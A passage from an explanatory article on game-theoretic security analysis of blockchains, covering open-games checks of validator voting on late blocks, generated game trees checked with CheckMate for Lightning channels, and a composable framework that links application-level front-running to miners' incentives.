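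The other test starts with a fork. The previous episode's proposer has held back a block, which arrives just after the honest proposer publishes block 4. The late block, block 5, has the same parent as block 4, and neither has any votes. It is an equilibrium for both validators to vote for block 4, and also for both to vote for block 5. If each picks at random, the software reports that both would gain by voting differently.

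CyberCat's explanation, that random votes may contradict each other and then earn nothing, doesn't fully account for the reported result. If matching votes earn 2 each and split votes earn 0, a validator whose partner flips a coin earns 1 on average whichever block it votes for, so flipping a coin is also a best reply. The reported result needs some asymmetry between the blocks. For example, if block 4 won every tie, voting for it would always earn 2, while flipping a coin would earn 1.5 on average. That tie rule reproduces all three results.

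The example shows that validators might go along with a late block, but not that delaying the block was profitable, because the proposer who delayed it moved before the episode began. The theory does not model clock time, so the modellers created the delay by giving the proposer and the validators different versions of the tree. They acknowledge that they cannot yet easily represent a proposer who waits and learns something in the meantime.

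### Two episodes with different futures

The result of a check can depend entirely on the continuation. Suppose the fork between blocks 4 and 5 lasts for two episodes, with two new validators in each. For simplicity, let a vote earn 2 if both validators in the next episode vote for the same block, and 0 otherwise. The rewards for votes in episode 2 then depend on episode 3, which is not in the model, so the modeller has to assume what happens there.

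| All four validators vote for | If later validators choose block 4 | If later validators choose block 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Block 4 | Equilibrium: each earns 2 | Fails: a validator in episode 2 would earn 2 instead of 0 by switching |
| Block 5 | Fails: a validator in episode 2 would earn 2 instead of 0 by switching | Equilibrium: each earns 2 |

Both assumptions are plausible. Validators in episode 3 would vote for block 5 if they expected those in episode 4 to do so, and the same is true of block 4. The outcome depends on the modeller's assumption even in a longer run. In a run of a hundred episodes, the last pair matches whatever the modeller assumes about the future, the pair before matches the last pair, and so on back to the start.

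Stopping the run without paying for the last votes is also an assumption. Under it, the validators in episode 2 would earn 0 whatever they did, so both rows would pass.

CyberCat's model keeps old votes, so later votes affect the result less. If all four validators vote for block 4, it leads by four votes to none, and two later votes for block 5 cannot change the winner. Voting for block 4 therefore passes the check under both assumptions. The result of a one-episode run still depends on the assumption, because block 4 would lead by only two votes to none, and two later votes for block 5 would produce a tie. If a tie earns no rewards, a validator who voted for block 4 earns 0. Had that validator voted for block 5 instead, block 5 would win by three votes to one and the validator would earn 2. When votes accumulate, it is therefore worth adding an episode or two to see whether the result changes.

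A more principled remedy is to derive future play from the strategy itself. The CyberCat Institute proposes placing the episode inside a Markov game, in which the strategy fixes the move in every state, and estimating one player's future income while the others keep to their strategies. In the two-episode example, a rule of always voting for block 4 would pass the check, because it implies a future in which everyone votes for block 4. Always voting for block 5 would pass as well. The method removes the arbitrary assumption but does not determine which equilibrium the validators will choose. The finite mining game avoids the problem of specifying future play because its rules define a last stage, from which backward induction gives every continuation.

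Passing the check therefore means that no player gains by changing one decision, given one starting tree and the chosen payoffs and continuation. It does not cover other trees or groups of players acting together, and it doesn't rule out other equilibria. Pavloff and colleagues, by contrast, prove a result about every Nash equilibrium of their Ethereum game, though only for two strategies. Software is most useful for trying many variants quickly, and the CyberCat researchers say being able to adapt a model matters more than finding the one true model.

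### Writing out the whole tree

Alternatively, a program can generate the entire game tree. *Game Modeling of Blockchain Protocols* (Rain, Petković Komel and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which the program builds the tree from the modeller's definitions of the players, the information to track, the possible actions, who moves next, when the game ends and what each player then earns. Doing nothing is also an option for every player at every turn, which is sensible because people may disconnect from the network.

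Their main examples come from Lightning, a system that lets two Bitcoin users exchange many payments while recording only two transactions on the blockchain. An earlier, hand-built model of how two users close their account had 221 nodes. The generated model has 2,131 because it includes sequences of moves that the earlier modellers had overlooked. Both models lead to the same conclusion about security. For routing a payment through other users, the tree has 21,688 nodes with three players and 144,342,306 with four.

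The payoffs can contain variables instead of numbers. If a fee is written as f, with the single condition f > 0, the result covers every positive fee. A check with fixed numbers covers only the values tried. For a double spend by a miner with 30% of the mining power, for example, a check with a payment of 2 block rewards would find no problem and a check with 3 would find one, but neither would locate the threshold of 2⅓. Payoffs can also include quantities smaller than any sum of money, such as a slight preference for completing a trade, which matter only when the money is equal.

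A tool called CheckMate then tests whether the intended course of play is secure. *Scaling CheckMate for Game-Theoretic Security* (2024) describes how it turns each action into a true-or-false variable and builds a formula that has a solution exactly when the game has the property being tested. CheckMate tests three properties: honest players don't lose money, groups don't gain by colluding, and players have no reason to leave the intended path and also choose well at every later point. A single formula for millions of nodes is hard to solve, so *Divide and Conquer* (Bocevska, Petković Komel and colleagues, 2025) splits the game tree into smaller games and combines the results.

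These tools don't yet suit consensus games. Rain and colleagues require a finite game in which players move one at a time, everyone sees all earlier moves, and no probabilities are involved. Their extension for outside events, such as a fall in prices, adds conditions but still doesn't include probabilities.

If validators voted one at a time, the problem with the late block would disappear, because the second validator could see the first vote and copy it. Leaving out the odds is a worse problem for mining. If the order of finders were fixed in advance, a ten-stage game would have only about four million nodes, well within the size that Rain and colleagues have generated. Checking every order would confirm that following the longest-chain rule from the start is a Nash equilibrium, since that result holds for every sequence of draws. But whether a miner should fight for a branch that is one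 block behind depends on the chance of finding the next two blocks, and a miner who knew the order would not face that choice.

### Joining the chain to the applications above it

Avarikioti, Fuchsbauer and colleagues (2025), in *A Composable Game-Theoretic Framework for Blockchains*, divide the system by layer instead of by time:

- In the application game, users of a program on the blockchain act, and the result is a set of transactions, each with a fee and a posting time.
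- The network game determines which miners see which transactions.
- In the blockchain game, miners decide which transactions to include and in what order.

To join the layers, they work out how miners would respond to every possible set of transactions and use the results as the application users' payoffs. The miners' responses serve as the continuation, which here comes from an equilibrium calculation. Because the calculation covers even sets of transactions that users would never send, the miners' reactions to unexpected moves are also credible. After weakly dominated strategies are removed, the users' strategies must form a Nash equilibrium that survives collusion.

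Their general theorem shows that two protocols that are secure separately stay secure together if each player's total earnings are the sum of their earnings from the two, and if what happens in one doesn't change the terms of the other. These conditions are strong, since most trouble comes from protocols that do affect each other. In one example, a payment passes through three linked Lightning channels, from Alice through Bob and Charlie to Dave. If Dave secretly gives Bob the code that releases the money, the two can leave Charlie out and keep his fee.

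In another example, a user places an order to buy an asset at any price up to l, and the current price is l − s. A miner who only includes the order earns the fee f, and the user saves s. But a miner can also buy the asset just before the user does, push the price up to l, and sell it just afterwards. The miner then earns f + s and the user saves nothing. Every miner who finds the block therefore deviates from the protocol whenever s is positive. A larger fee does not change this, because the miner earns it either way. This deviation does not show up in an analysis of the chain alone, because the extra income comes from the application.

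The proposed remedy is for the user to send the order only to a trusted miner who always includes it honestly. If that miner has 10% of the mining power, the order waits ten blocks on average, or about 100 minutes in Bitcoin.

Avarikioti and colleagues think that open games are too abstract to give concrete results about blockchains and that tools such as CheckMate leave out the links between layers. The criticism of open games is partly fair, because the late-block test gave a concrete result for only one starting tree at a time. Avarikioti and colleagues' own framework does not yet cover the hardest part of consensus. In their standard blockchain game, all miners build on the same chain, nobody withholds a block, and there are no block rewards. The miners in the buying example break the protocol by rearranging transactions inside a block, not by forking.

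The framework is designed to let others replace the blockchain game with a richer one, and the finite mining game gives an idea of what would happen. Suppose a rival has already included the user's order in the first of three blocks and collected f + s. A miner with power α can fork, include the order again and collect the same income if the fork wins. The calculation is the same as for a double spend, with f + s in place of the payment, so a single valuable order can make forking worthwhile.
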